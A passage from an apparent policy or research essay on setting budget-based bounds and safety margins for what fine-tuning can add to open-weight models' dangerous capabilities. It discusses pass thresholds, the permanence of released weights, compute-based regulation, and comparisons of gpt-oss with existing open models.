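### A bound with a stated budget and a margin

The case for setting some bound is that derivatives are fairly predictable within a limited budget. On four of the six tests that Zhang and colleagues studied, the top scores for a given amount of pre-training changed little from one period to the next. A few good demonstrations often reveal most of a hidden capability, and creating a new one usually takes resources that a budget can include or exclude, such as outside solutions or a long training run.

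A defensible claim would be narrower than the original argument's conclusion. For example, a developer could claim that an expert team with $5 million of compute, named datasets and specified tools could not raise the model above a certain score, and that the model would become dangerous only at a score 20 points higher. Others could then judge whether the budget is realistic and whether 20 points is enough.

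The size of the margin should depend on the skill. For tests of knowledge, the measured gaps between base models and derivatives suggest that a small margin may be enough, provided that the attacker has no large supply of facts the model lacks. In mathematics, even a 50-point margin would have been too small for R1-Zero, and other skills that a program can check probably need large margins too. A small gap in the past is reassuring only if someone has seriously tried to widen it. For example, DeepSeek reports no huge improvement in software engineering from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, but explains that it had not yet used much reinforcement learning on such tasks because they take so long to evaluate.

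Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer of this kind, in which developers test a model with the best improvements available, treat the result as a lower bound, and apply safeguards before the model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Their example is a 2023 Anthropic policy that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and set off an alarm if the model passed half the tasks.

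Counting a 10% success rate as a pass is much more cautious than requiring reliable success, but it still misses some tasks that the model could do reliably after reweighting. A task that the model completes 1% of the time would count as a failure, though ideal reweighting at β = 0.1 would raise its success rate to 99.6%. Actual training often achieves less, as it did in Yue and colleagues' experiment. A tester could set the pass mark by fine-tuning similar models and recording the lowest initial success rate that training can make reliable.

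### Why public weights make any bound temporary

A tester's budget represents one attacker at one time, but public weights remain available to everyone. Computing gets cheaper, training methods improve, and later models can write training demonstrations that no model could have written when the tester set the ceiling. A ceiling based on $5 million today may be a poor guide to what the same sum will buy in three years. If the estimate turns out to be wrong, the developer cannot withdraw the weights.

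Davidson and colleagues point out that a company that keeps its weights private can monitor how customers use the model, limit or remove features, and stop risky projects, so it may need a smaller buffer. A developer that makes its weights public needs the whole buffer in place before release.

Regulation based on the size of training runs has a similar weakness. Davidson and colleagues argue that authorities could identify the few organisations able to train a leading model, because they need so many specialised chips, but would miss the much larger number able to improve one. None of the fine-tuning in their survey used more than about a tenth of the computation of the original training, and most used less than a hundredth. A rule that applied only to modifications that used a large fraction of the original computation would not have covered any of it. Davidson and colleagues therefore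 want regulation to cover later improvements and how people use the models as well.

A bound can still be useful even if someone with unlimited resources could exceed it. An attacker who could afford to train an equally good model from scratch would not need the published weights. As the assumed budget approaches that level, the bound becomes weaker, but the released model also adds less to what the attacker can do. The bound matters most at lower budgets, where the weights make possible something the attacker could not otherwise afford.

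For this reason, Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with existing open models. On most biology tests, at least one of these models scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the malicious fine-tuning. The researchers did not fine-tune the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could already do and makes the release of gpt-oss look like a larger step than it was.

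Comparisons with existing models can be misleading over time. If each new release is only slightly more capable than the last, each one can look acceptable while the best open model steadily approaches a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also judge each release by its absolute capability. When better fine-tuning methods appear, older releases need the same check, because their weights are still in circulation and their ceilings were measured before those methods existed.
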